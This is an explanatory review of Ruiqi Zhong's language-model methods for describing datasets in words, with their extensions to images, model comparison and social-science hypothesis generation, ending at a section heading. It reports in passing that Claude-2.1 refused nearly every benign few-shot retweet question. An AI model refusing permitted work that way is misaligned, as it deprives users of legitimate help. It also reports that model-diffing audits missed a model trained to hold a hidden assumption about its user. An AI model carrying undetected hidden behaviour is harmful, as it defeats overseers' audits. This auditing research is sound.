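# How Ruiqi Zhong's work on explaining datasets with language models was received and extended

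## The original papers, 2022 to 2024: proposing descriptions and checking them

A language model can help explain a dataset by writing short plain-English statements about it, which a second step checks against the data. Ruiqi Zhong, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this approach with co-authors in four papers between 2022 and 2024. A doctor comparing patients' reports on two drugs, or an airline comparing its good and bad reviews, may have many thousands of short texts, too many to read.

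Older tools count words. A naive Bayes classifier can list the words that best separate two collections. A topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) sorts a collection into topics, each a list of words that tend to occur together. Someone still has to guess what the lists mean. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran LDA on requests people had typed into ChatGPT. One topic came out as "ar prompt description detailed", and they had to read the requests to learn that these users wanted prompts for an image generator.

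Zhong's systems return a natural language predicate, a short statement such as "mentions lack of legroom" that is true or false of a single text (or of a single image, in later work such as VisDiff). One model, the proposer, reads a few samples and suggests candidate predicates, also called hypotheses. Another, the validator, checks each candidate on many samples. The scores below come from models that date from 2020 to 2024.

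### Proposing and re-ranking

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built the first version of the method around OpenAI's GPT-3. It looks for a description that fits one collection of texts better than another. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 word fragments at a time, so the proposer's prompt held five texts from each collection. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completed with something like "is more positive".

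Five random texts may not show the difference, especially when the collections overlap. To choose better ones, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which collection a text came from. They drew ten sets of texts from the 5% it classified most confidently, ten from the top 20% and ten from all the texts, then took two completions per set, for a total of 60 candidates.

Many of the 60 candidates describe chance features of the few texts in the prompt, so the second step tests them on more texts. The validator, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, receives one text from each collection and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the texts the second time. A yes followed by a no scores 1, two identical answers score ½, and a no followed by a yes scores 0, so a bias toward answering yes does not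 count in a candidate's favor. They averaged each candidate's scores over 400 random pairs and kept the five candidates with the highest averages.

Neither model had been trained for its task, so the researchers built a dataset to train both further. They wrote 302 descriptions with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 generate texts to match each one, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't match.

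The main test used 54 yes-or-no text classification tasks for which people had already written a description of the "yes" class. The authors graded the output without knowing which version of the system had produced it. When the system used the largest GPT-3 with further training and re-ranking, at least one of its five descriptions matched or came close to the human one in 41 tasks (76%). A smaller GPT-3 with neither training nor re-ranking did so in 4 tasks (7%). Re-ranking alone raised the smaller model's result to 31%, and adding training raised it to 61%, so most of the gain came from the method and the rest from the larger model.

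The 76% figure credits the system for the best of five descriptions per task. Counting only the top-ranked description, it drops to 32 tasks, or 59%. Two of the six outright failures, however, were graded too harshly. They came from a dataset that many researchers had used to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as film reviews and plot summaries, which the graders marked as unrelated to the annotations. Zhong and colleagues then checked the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset and found that the system's description was more accurate than the annotations, because the compilers had taken one class from review snippets and the other from plot summaries.

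The system reported a similarly surprising pattern in a dataset of spam text messages, which was that spam had more hyperlinks. The researchers gave ten of their own work messages, all with links, to a classifier trained on that dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. This was a stronger check than re-ranking because it tested whether changing the feature changed the classifier's output.

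### Adding the user's goal

Two collections usually differ in many ways, and the 2022 system took no input about which difference its user cared about. A teacher who wants to know how good essays differ from weak ones in style, for example, has little use for a finding about their topics. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the user's goal part of the input in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. They named the task D5 and justified its two steps with Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan's account of human discovery, in which people first brainstorm and then test.

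D5 also simplified the check. The validator now judges one text at a time, and the validity score of a hypothesis *h* is the share of collection A for which it is true, minus the share of collection B:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

Here T(h, x) is 1 if *h* is true of text *x* and 0 if it is false, with values in between for doubtful cases. If 30% of one airline's reviews mention a lack of legroom and 14% of another's do, the score is the difference, 0.16. A finding can have a high score without being useful. For example, "achieves higher scores" is true of every high-scoring essay, but the teacher learns nothing from it. The researchers therefore rated relevance to the goal separately, on a scale from 0 to 2.

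They split each collection in half. The system worked on one half, and the other served as held-out data, which researchers use only to test hypotheses. Without such a split, a quirk of the texts that prompted a hypothesis would count as evidence for it.

Since nobody knows the right answer for most real collections, Zhong and colleagues first built an artificial test, SynD5, with 300 problems whose answers they knew. For each problem, a language model wrote two collections of text that differed in the way the goal specified, such as topic (sport or art), and also in a more obvious way, such as language (English or French). A system that ignored the goal would tend to report the more obvious difference. They used another model, Claude 1.3, to judge whether the system's top answer meant the same as the correct one.

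| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Adding the goal and adding the validator both helped, and they helped most together. Even so, the best version found the exact answer in just over a quarter of the problems. Many of the misses were close, and when the researchers also accepted answers similar to the right one, GPT-4 reached 53% with both additions and 24% with neither. On real problems, the researchers rated 79% of GPT-3's hypotheses as fully relevant when the prompt included the goal, and 52% when it did not.

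### What human readers confirmed

For those real problems, the group spent nine months assembling OpenD5, a set of 675 comparisons from business, the social sciences, the humanities, health and machine learning, containing 4.4 million texts. The system produced 3,296 discoveries on this set. Checking them by hand was expensive because crowdworkers had to read up to 200 held-out texts for each discovery, and checking just 21 cost about $1,500.

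The researchers kept 13 of the 21 hypotheses, using the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to hold the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported findings that are false) at 10%. Without some such control, one or two of 21 hypotheses would probably pass by luck. The procedure sorts the p-values (the chance of seeing so large a difference if none existed) from smallest to largest. In its textbook form, the thirteenth of 21 must not exceed 13/21 of 10%, or 6.2%. The weakest of the 13, a small difference between news headlines from 2010 and 2014, had a p-value of 7.0%, so a strict reading would leave 12.

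It is tempting to take 13 out of 21 as a success rate of 62% and apply it to the other 3,275 discoveries. The way the 21 were chosen rules this out. <br>

Zhong and colleagues picked them by hand for being relevant, typical of likely uses, easy for a layperson to judge, and likely to reach a small p-value on a small sample. A random draw would contain more weak and obscure candidates. The eight that dropped out may still be true, since a real but small difference can easily go undetected in fewer than 200 texts. The share of the 3,296 that would hold up is therefore unknown.

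The human check also allows a comparison between the validator's scores and people's. These are six of the 13:

| Predicate | Collections compared | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions lack of legroom" | Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary and of Air Canada | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | Trump's and Obama's speeches on immigrants | 0.19 | 0.09 |
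| "mentions children or family" | Women's and men's accounts of happy moments | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | Headlines of 2020 and of 2019 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| "contains keywords related to business, finance or trading" | Tweets by bots and by people | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling" | One group of poems and the rest | 0.45 | 0.09 |

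The model gave a higher score than people did in all 13 cases, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the model scored the half of the data used to generate the hypotheses, while people scored the held-out half. Crowdworkers could also give hedged answers such as "likely yes", which pull an average towards the middle. Still, the model's score of 0.38 for legroom would lead a user to think the difference more than twice as large as human readers found it. The order of the model's scores was more reliable than their size, with a rank correlation of 71% between model and people. The authors called the model's scores "informative yet unreliable", and 13 hand-picked cases are too few to conclude much more.

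### Sorting one collection into described groups

Often there is only one collection, and the user wants to know what kinds of text it contains. Clustering algorithms group similar texts, but the user does not control what counts as similar, and the groups have no labels. In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) presented a method for a task they named GoalEx. The method writes the descriptions first, then uses each one to define a group.

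The proposer reads part of the collection along with a goal, such as "cluster based on sentiment", and suggests 30 to 50 descriptions over several prompts. The validator, which this paper calls the assigner, then decides for every text and every description whether the description is true of the text. The answers fill a matrix of ones and zeros. The paper illustrates it with five texts and four candidates:

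| Text | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last step selects as many candidates as the user wants groups, so that each text falls into exactly one group as nearly as possible. Each text that no group covers adds 1 to a total penalty, and each surplus group for a text adds a smaller amount, 0.5 by default. Suppose the user wants three groups. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 cover every text exactly once, so their penalty is 0. Replacing candidate 3 with candidate 4 leaves out text d and covers text e twice, which raises the penalty to 1.5. Candidates 2, 3 and 4 also have a penalty of 1.5, because they miss b and cover c twice. Candidates 1, 3 and 4 have a penalty of 2. With dozens of candidates and thousands of texts, there are too many combinations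 to list like this, so the researchers used integer linear programming, a standard optimization technique for whole-number choices.

To test whether the method follows the user's goal, Wang and colleagues generated 1,024 texts that could be sorted by topic, language or style. They scored the groups with F1, which measures how well a group includes the right texts and leaves out the wrong ones. A perfect score is 100, and random sorting scored 27. When asked to sort by language, the method scored 97. Two methods based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 25 and 27, apparently because they still sorted by topic. LDA scored 83 on language, which is understandable because each language has its own words.

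The method did much worse on style, scoring 31, barely above chance. The score rose to 45 after the researchers switched to GPT-4 as proposer and GPT-3.5 as assigner. Even then, the description of the group that best matched the poems was about bringing in foreign languages, which the user had not asked about.

On 12 real collections, the selected groups covered 66% of the texts. Ordinary clustering puts every text in a group, but the authors argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into one that doesn't fit. Crowdworkers who saw a text with two descriptions picked the right one 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the better of two older methods and 50% expected from guessing.

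### Predicates inside statistical models

Until then, comparing two collections of texts and clustering one had required separate systems. The 2024 paper handles both by using predicates as some of the parameters of an ordinary statistical model. Each predicate has a numerical weight, and a text's score is the sum of the weights of the predicates that are true of it. If "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3, an English text about cooking scores −5 and a French text about football scores 3. The model assigns a higher probability to texts with higher scores. Different rules for how the weights can vary produce a clustering model, a model of change over time, or a classifier.

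The predicates are hard to find because gradient descent, the usual way to fit a model, works by adjusting numbers in small steps, and a sentence can't be adjusted that way. Zhong and colleagues used a method called continuous relaxation. They replaced each predicate with a direction in the space of text embeddings, and treated a text as more or less "true" depending on how closely its embedding lined up with that direction. Once gradient descent had found good directions, they turned them back into words by sorting sample texts by how well they lined up, showing a language model the sorted list, and asking it what set the texts near the end apart. They kept the five suggestions whose true-or-false answers best tracked the numerical scores. They then repeated the cycle ten times, each time replacing the least useful predicate.

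On five collections with known topics, the new method's average clustering F1 (now on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.64. GoalEx scored 0.62, and simply prompting a language model for predicates scored 0.27. Removing the relaxation lowered the new method's score to 0.56, and removing the repeated cycles lowered it to 0.53. Its 0.02 lead over GoalEx comes entirely from one collection, of legislative bills, where it scored 0.45 against 0.33. On encyclopaedia articles, GoalEx was ahead by 0.75 to 0.68. The stronger argument for the newer framework is that it handles more tasks, including modelling trends, which GoalEx cannot do. On artificial time series it averaged 0.64, but only 0.47 after the researchers shuffled the order of the texts, so it was using their order as well as their content.

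One application compared two language models, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus. In 2024 they were rated about equally on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models with similar overall ratings can still be good at different things, so the researchers fitted their classifier to users' queries and votes, with three predicates. Llama-3 did better when the query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The site's maintainers had reached much the same view by reading through the data, which supports the finding but means it was not new to them.

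### Limits the authors stated

All four papers describe patterns without explaining what causes them, and the D5 paper is the most explicit about the risk of misinterpreting those patterns. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Zhong and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that family matters more to women, because women may mention all kinds of people more often. The crowdworkers could also have introduced bias if they tend to associate women's activities with family.

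The systems also produced redundant descriptions. D5's findings from airline reviews included one about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff, and its evaluation did not penalize the duplication. Zhong and his coauthors still listed redundant predicates among the faults of their 2024 framework.

The wording of descriptions caused subtler problems. D5 once generated the claim that reviews of American Airlines more often mention "American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, this would score well even if Delta's staff were equally rude, because reviews of Delta would rarely mention American's staff. Other predicates are ambiguous when applied to real sentences. For example, it is unclear whether "I woke up this morning" mentions people.

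Some judgments need an expert, such as whether a drug report refers to psychedelics or whether a contract grants an irrevocable licence. In the D5 paper, Zhong and his coauthors added that they were mostly not experts outside machine learning, and had guessed from published papers which questions a specialist would want answered.

The last obstacle was cost, which remained after models replaced the crowdworkers. GoalEx worked best with GPT-4 and Claude, which were then expensive to run on a large collection. In the 2024 framework, a language model must judge every candidate predicate against every text, so 50 candidates and 10,000 texts require 500,000 judgments.

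## Extensions to images and to comparing language models, 2023 to 2026

Much of the early work that extended the method came from people close to Zhong. He co-authored VisDiff, a 2023 system for images. Lisa Dunlap, one of its two lead authors, later led VibeCheck, which compares language models. Zhong was not an author of VibeCheck, but his adviser Jacob Steinhardt was, and the team thanked Zhong in the acknowledgments for introducing them to automated data analysis. Dunlap also co-authored a toolkit based on sparse autoencoders, led by Nick Jiang and Xiaoqing Sun. In 2026, researchers in Karlsruhe and at Oregon State University who had not worked on any of these papers also adopted the method.

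### Differences between sets of images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a method for describing how one set of images differs from another. No model at the time could take in thousands of images, so VisDiff first turns the images into text. BLIP-2 captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4, the proposer, suggests differences based on the 40 captions. The researchers repeated this with fresh samples and pooled the suggestions.

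The validator, which the paper calls the ranker, is CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in a common space. The closer an image is to a phrase in that space, the better the phrase is taken to fit it. VisDiff scores each phrase by its AUROC, the probability that a random image from the first set fits the phrase better than a random image from the second. A score of 0.5 means the phrase does not separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Using CLIP also reduces the heavy computation that was a problem for the text systems, because CLIP processes each image only once, however many phrases there are to check.

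To test VisDiff, the researchers assembled VisDiffBench, 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers collected 100 Bing images for each sentence. One hard pair contrasts people practicing yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving half a point for a partial match.

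| Difficulty | Top answer | Best of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |

GPT-4 helped write the questions, propose the answers and grade them, so the human check on its grading is important. On 200 answers, its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the average grade from four people. That is good enough to compare versions of the system, though individual grades can still be wrong. When the researchers replaced CLIP as the validator with a model that answered yes-or-no questions about each image, the top-answer score on the hard pairs fell from 61% to 38%.

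In one application, the VisDiff researchers compared ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with ImageNetV2, which other researchers built in 2019 by imitating the original procedure. Models trained on ImageNet do 11 to 14% worse on ImageNetV2, for reasons that had remained unclear. VisDiff's top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". All of ImageNet dates from before 2012, but part of ImageNetV2 dates from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. The VisDiff researchers confirmed the difference in dates by finding photographs of the 2012 Olympics in ImageNetV2. They conjectured that this difference explains the drop in accuracy, but did not test this directly.

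VisDiff described the images that two ResNet classifiers got wrong as showing "people interacting with objects". The researchers checked this by using a separate object detector to find the images with people in them, and confirmed that the classifiers were about 3 percentage points less accurate on those images.

VisDiff also compared photographs that people had found easy or hard to remember. The memorable ones more often showed people, close-ups and humorous scenes, and the forgettable ones showed landscapes and urban environments. Earlier research on memory had found much the same, so this result is mainly evidence that the method is accurate.

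Later groups changed the proposer and kept the second step. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gave the proposer a graph summarizing each set instead of separate captions, and did better than the original in five of six comparisons on VisDiff's image pairs. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues used newer models that accept many images at once. With these models, captioning no longer had a clear advantage over showing the proposer the images.

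The separate validator still helped. On three sets of traffic images, the two-step system's top answers scored 73%, 56% and 64%. A single model that was given 100 images from each set and ranked its own suggestions scored 64%, 53% and 49%. Truetsch and colleagues then shuffled each pair of sets together until no real difference remained. The single model still reported the original difference in 35% of cases, apparently because it could recognize two kinds of image in the mixture. CLIP-style scoring guards against this error because it averages over each whole set.

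Neither approach could reliably find rare differences. As the researchers added filler images to both sets, accuracy held up until about half the images were filler, then fell quickly. In one driving dataset, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, so a random sample of 20 vehicles has about one chance in a thousand of including one. If the proposer sees no ambulances, it has no reason to suggest a hypothesis about them, and the validator tests only the hypotheses that the proposer suggests.

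### Paired answers from two language models

Differences between two language models' answers may come from the questions that each model received. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *VibeCheck* by comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. They looked for "vibes", their term for scales, such as formal to friendly, along which two answers can differ.

The proposer, GPT-4o, reads five prompts at a time, each with both models' answers, and suggests scales. Two validators, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, each give a score of 1 if model A's answer is further along the scale, −1 if model B's is, and 0 for a tie. As in the 2022 system, each validator judges every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

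Dunlap and colleagues set three tests for a useful trait:

- The two validators agree about it. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the researchers dropped traits below 0.2.
- It tells the models apart. They dropped traits whose average score was below 0.05.
- It helps to predict which answer users prefer. They measured this for the traits together, and did not use it to filter individual ones.

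VibeCheck then returns to the answers whose author it still gets wrong and looks for new traits in them.

The main trial used Chatbot Arena votes on Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, much like the comparison in Zhong's 2024 paper. Predictions based on the traits were correct 80% of the time for which model had written an answer and 61% of the time for which answer the user preferred, with chance at 50% for both. Llama-3 was friendlier and funnier, used more bold and italic type, and commented less on ethics.

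A baseline of ten general traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance predicted preferences the same 61% of the time, although it identified the model only 72% of the time. Searching the answers for traits therefore helped to tell the models apart, but hardly helped to explain what users liked. Dunlap and colleagues also reported 89% accuracy at predicting preferences between image captions, but those preferences came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from people.

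VibeCheck compared its results with those of an earlier study in which 200 annotators had described how ChatGPT's answers differed from people's. It found most of the same traits, including ChatGPT's formality, longer answers and lack of emotion. It missed that GPT may fabricate facts and that GPT sticks to the question while people stray from it. The researchers attributed both omissions to using GPT to propose the traits, since both relate to GPT's own weaknesses. The first omission is serious for anyone choosing a model, because a reader who doesn't know the facts may be unable to tell a false statement from a true one.

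The threshold for agreement, a kappa of 0.2, was also low. If two verdicts are equally common, judges at that threshold agree 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The top ten traits in the Chatbot Arena trial had higher kappas, from 0.32 to 0.64, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledged that their inexpensive judges were often wrong and that models tend to favor their own output. They also found that repeated runs could produce different traits.

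### Sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, work first released in December 2025, replaced the proposer's reading of a few samples with a scan of every text. A language model represents each word fragment it reads as a list of numbers, *x*, most of which mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this list as a much longer one, *a*, in which only a few entries are active, and then tries to reconstruct the original from it:

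a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the network learns the weights W and b. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and *x* and penalizes *a* for having many active entries, so each entry of *a*, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To name a feature, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. The autoencoder in this study had 65,536 features.

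To compare two collections, the researchers run all the texts through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of which models wrote them. They count how often each feature appears in each collection and subtract one share from the other, as in D5's validity score. A language model then relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and summarizes them as at most ten hypotheses, which another model checks against the texts.

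The researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than any of them, by 20 percentage points. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton and ended with a question about how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the description did not include a basket and answered for more than one reading of the question.

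The researchers also used the features to find pairs that occur together. In the training data for the model Tulu-3, mathematical prompts tended to occur with answers containing "I hope it is correct". The researchers wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some coding questions, while the comparable Llama model never used it.

Having a language model read every pair of answers and propose differences used two to eight times as many tokens as this method. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier online version of the work, reported that the method used 0.7 million tokens against 3.3 million for one pair of models, and 3.5 million against 25.3 million for three comparisons among many models. The saving grows with the number of comparisons because the autoencoder's features can be reused. Jiang and colleagues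 also found larger average differences with the autoencoder than with direct prompting, but cautioned that the results depend on which features the autoencoder has learned, and so on its training data.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found less of a gap. They share an author, Neel Nanda, with the toolkit paper. They compared an improved version of VibeCheck's approach with an adapted version of the autoencoder method, and questioned the use of a single difference score. If a hypothesis applies to a share *f* of the prompts and picks the right model with accuracy *acc* when it applies, the score is

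f × (2 × acc − 1)

A trait that appears in 10% of cases and is always right gets the same score, 0.10, as a trait that appears in every case and is right 55% of the time. D5's validity score likewise cannot distinguish a rare but highly predictive feature from a common but barely predictive one.

When Kempf and colleagues measured frequency and accuracy separately on 500 held-out prompts, the two methods performed about equally well. They differed more in the kind of finding they produced. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompting method reported that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw those tables. A direct count confirmed the change, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. The autoencoder method's lower cost is therefore a better-supported advantage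 than the larger differences it reports, and many users would find the prompting method's wording more helpful.

People who compare models have no agreed measure either. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them PhD students, about how they judge many outputs at once. The interviewees often spoke of "diversity" or "the distribution", but had no common way to measure either for text. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. A tool can therefore find the largest difference by its own measure and still miss the one its user cares about. The interviewees were recruited through personal contacts and can't represent the whole field, but their answers fit the variety of scores in these papers.

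Reif and colleagues also tested a graph that merges many outputs into one picture. It helped 36 participants judge which of two sets was more varied. But when 40 participants had to identify specific differences between two sets of 20 outputs, they were more accurate with a plain list. For samples that small, reading the outputs is still a sensible alternative to using an automated system.

### Checking what a change did to a model

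Developers often alter a model for one purpose and need to know what else has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding these other changes, and cites Zhong's 2022 and 2023 papers and VibeCheck as predecessors. The method groups prompts by subject and collects answers from the model before and after the change. A proposer then writes one hypothesis per group from about 20 pairs of answers. A validator receives the hypothesis and a held-out answer, with no label showing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of each version. The false discovery rate is kept at 5%.

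They first instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas and tried to recover the persona from its answers on 35 other subjects. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona. On average, only 65% of the subjects led to the right persona, but nearly all the hypotheses passed validation. Most of the hypotheses that missed the persona described related but vaguer traits. A hypothesis can therefore help distinguish two versions of a model without identifying what the developer changed.

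The researchers then examined three real changes. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs:

| Change to the model | Personality prompts (of 135) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (of 50) | Prompts about misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

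After one of the fact edits, which concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model began to mention Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers and even described entertainers as political figures. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. The system reported nothing for Harry Potter on personality prompts, which is also encouraging because an unreliable system would probably have reported something.

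Generating and checking a hypothesis cost about 9 cents, whereas Zhong and his co-authors paid people roughly $70 to check each of D5's discoveries. However, the cheaper check relies on a model's judgment, and Pope and colleagues warn that a validated hypothesis may still contain inaccurate clauses.

Audits of this kind also depend on the prompts. Kempf and colleagues tested both of their methods on a model that had been trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was female. Neither method detected the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave it any chance to appear, and it did not appear in the model's answers to those few. Kempf and colleagues concluded that neither method had been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

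## Hypothesis generation in the social sciences, 2024 and 2025

Social scientists often start with a question about an outcome, such as why one headline gets more clicks than another or which arguments persuade people. From 2024, several groups used language models to search texts for features that predict such outcomes.

### From two collections to an outcome

Comparing two collections is a special case of this task, in which the outcome is yes or no. Mix the collections together and give each text a value *Y*, which is 1 if it came from collection A and 0 if it came from B. A predicate that is true more often in A than in B then predicts *Y*. D5's validity score measures how often the predicate is true in each collection. The separation score, which a 2025 method called HypotheSAEs uses, looks at the same data from the other side:

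S(h) = average of Y when h is true − average of Y when h is false

In the earlier legroom example (30% against 14%, a validity score of 0.16), suppose both airlines have the same number of reviews. The first airline accounts for 68% of the reviews that mention legroom and 45% of those that don't, so the separation score is 0.23. Validity is the covariance of *h* and *Y* divided by the variance of *Y*, and separation is the same covariance divided by the variance of *h*, so the two scores always have the same sign.

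Zhong and colleagues' OpenD5 already contained problems of this kind, such as comparing descriptions of successful and failed startups, or headlines from when the S&P stock index rose and when it fell. The newer formulation also allows outcomes with many values, such as star ratings. A regression can then test many hypotheses together and measure only what each one adds to the rest, which penalizes the redundant findings that D5's evaluation accepted.

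### The economists' version

D5 took its two steps from a 2022 working paper by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan. In the journal version, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they point out that researchers test ideas formally but come up with them informally. They propose a procedure for coming up with ideas and try it on judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial, using records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

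Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict, from a defendant's mug shot alone, whether a judge would detain the defendant. Detention rates in the top and bottom quarters of its predictions differed by 20.4 percentage points. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

To find out which facial features mattered, the researchers altered mug shots to change the predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. Paid participants looked at pairs of altered photos, guessed which one had the higher predicted chance, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose to nearly 70%, and many of them named grooming as the feature that differed. Other participants rated mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then repeated the procedure with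 grooming held constant and found a second feature, a heavy or wide face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter.

Ludwig and Mullainathan require only that a generated hypothesis correlate with the outcome, and leave causal tests for later. They did run one suggestive experiment, in which people acting as judges were more likely to detain defendants whose photos had been randomly altered to make them look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced.

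Ludwig and Mullainathan also explain why reading a few examples is a poor way to find hypotheses. If every case has 100 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and only one affects the outcome, two cases with different outcomes will differ on about 50 features, nearly all of them irrelevant. A language model that reads only a few texts has a milder form of this problem, which is why D5 checks its proposals afterwards. Ludwig and Mullainathan's procedure and Zhong's 2024 optimization algorithm both find a pattern in the whole dataset before anyone names it.

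The later methods differ in how much they draw on Zhong's work. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, which builds on the economists' work. The paper cites D5 as related work but does not test against it. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with several of the same authors, describes D5 and cites Zhong's 2024 algorithm but includes neither in its comparison of methods. HypotheSAEs is directly linked to Zhong's work. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues used his 2024 algorithm as a baseline, took two measures from his paper and thanked him for discussing the algorithm with them.

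### HypoGeniC: learning from wrong predictions

HypoGeniC keeps a bank of 3 or 20 hypotheses. A language model writes the initial ones from a few labelled examples, such as pairs of tweets marked with which got more retweets. For each new example, the hypotheses with the highest rewards each produce a prediction, and the method updates their rewards:

reward = share of correct predictions + α × √(log t / n)

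Here *n* is the number of examples on which the method has tried the hypothesis, *t* is the number of examples so far, and α sets the size of the bonus. The second term is larger for hypotheses with few trials, so the method gives a new one a chance before discarding it. The formula comes from research on slot-machine problems, in which a gambler must choose between a machine that has paid well and an unfamiliar one.

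When enough hypotheses predict an example wrongly, the method sets that example aside. Once it has collected ten, the language model writes new hypotheses to explain them, and the method keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards, old or new, in its bank. In the paper's illustration, the bank includes the hypothesis that tweets with commands such as "RT this" get more retweets. After the hypotheses in the bank predict wrongly on a pair of basketball tweets, the model writes a new hypothesis that tweets naming specific people or places get more retweets.

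Zhou and colleagues compared HypoGeniC with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees three labelled examples and then answers directly. The table gives each method's accuracy on three real tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Headline with more clicks | Tweet with more retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2.1 | 51.0 → 75.3 | 60.0 → 61.3 | 0.3 → 62.0 |
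| Mixtral | 56.3 → 68.0 | 55.3 → 60.3 | 48.7 → 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.0 → 60.7 | 60.0 → 63.7 | 62.0 → 61.0 |

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the paper's average gain of 24.9 points on retweets is misleading because Claude-2.1's safety training made it refuse nearly every few-shot question. Without Claude-2.1, the average gain is 6.5 points. The paper also reports the best score from all the settings tried, which favors HypoGeniC. The gains on fake reviews are the most convincing and were statistically significant for Claude-2.1 and Mixtral.

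RoBERTa, a smaller model trained directly on 200 examples, did better on fake reviews, with 84.0% accuracy, but was at chance on headlines and retweets. On reviews of hotels in other cities, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 11 points, while HypoGeniC's rose by about 3. A stated hypothesis may carry over to new data better than the word patterns a trained classifier learns.

Some hypotheses repeated published findings, for example that fake reviews use more emotional language. Others seemed new, for example that genuine reviews more often mention weddings and other special occasions. Here, "new" means that the researchers searched Google Scholar and found no earlier report.

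### HypoBench: planted and real hypotheses

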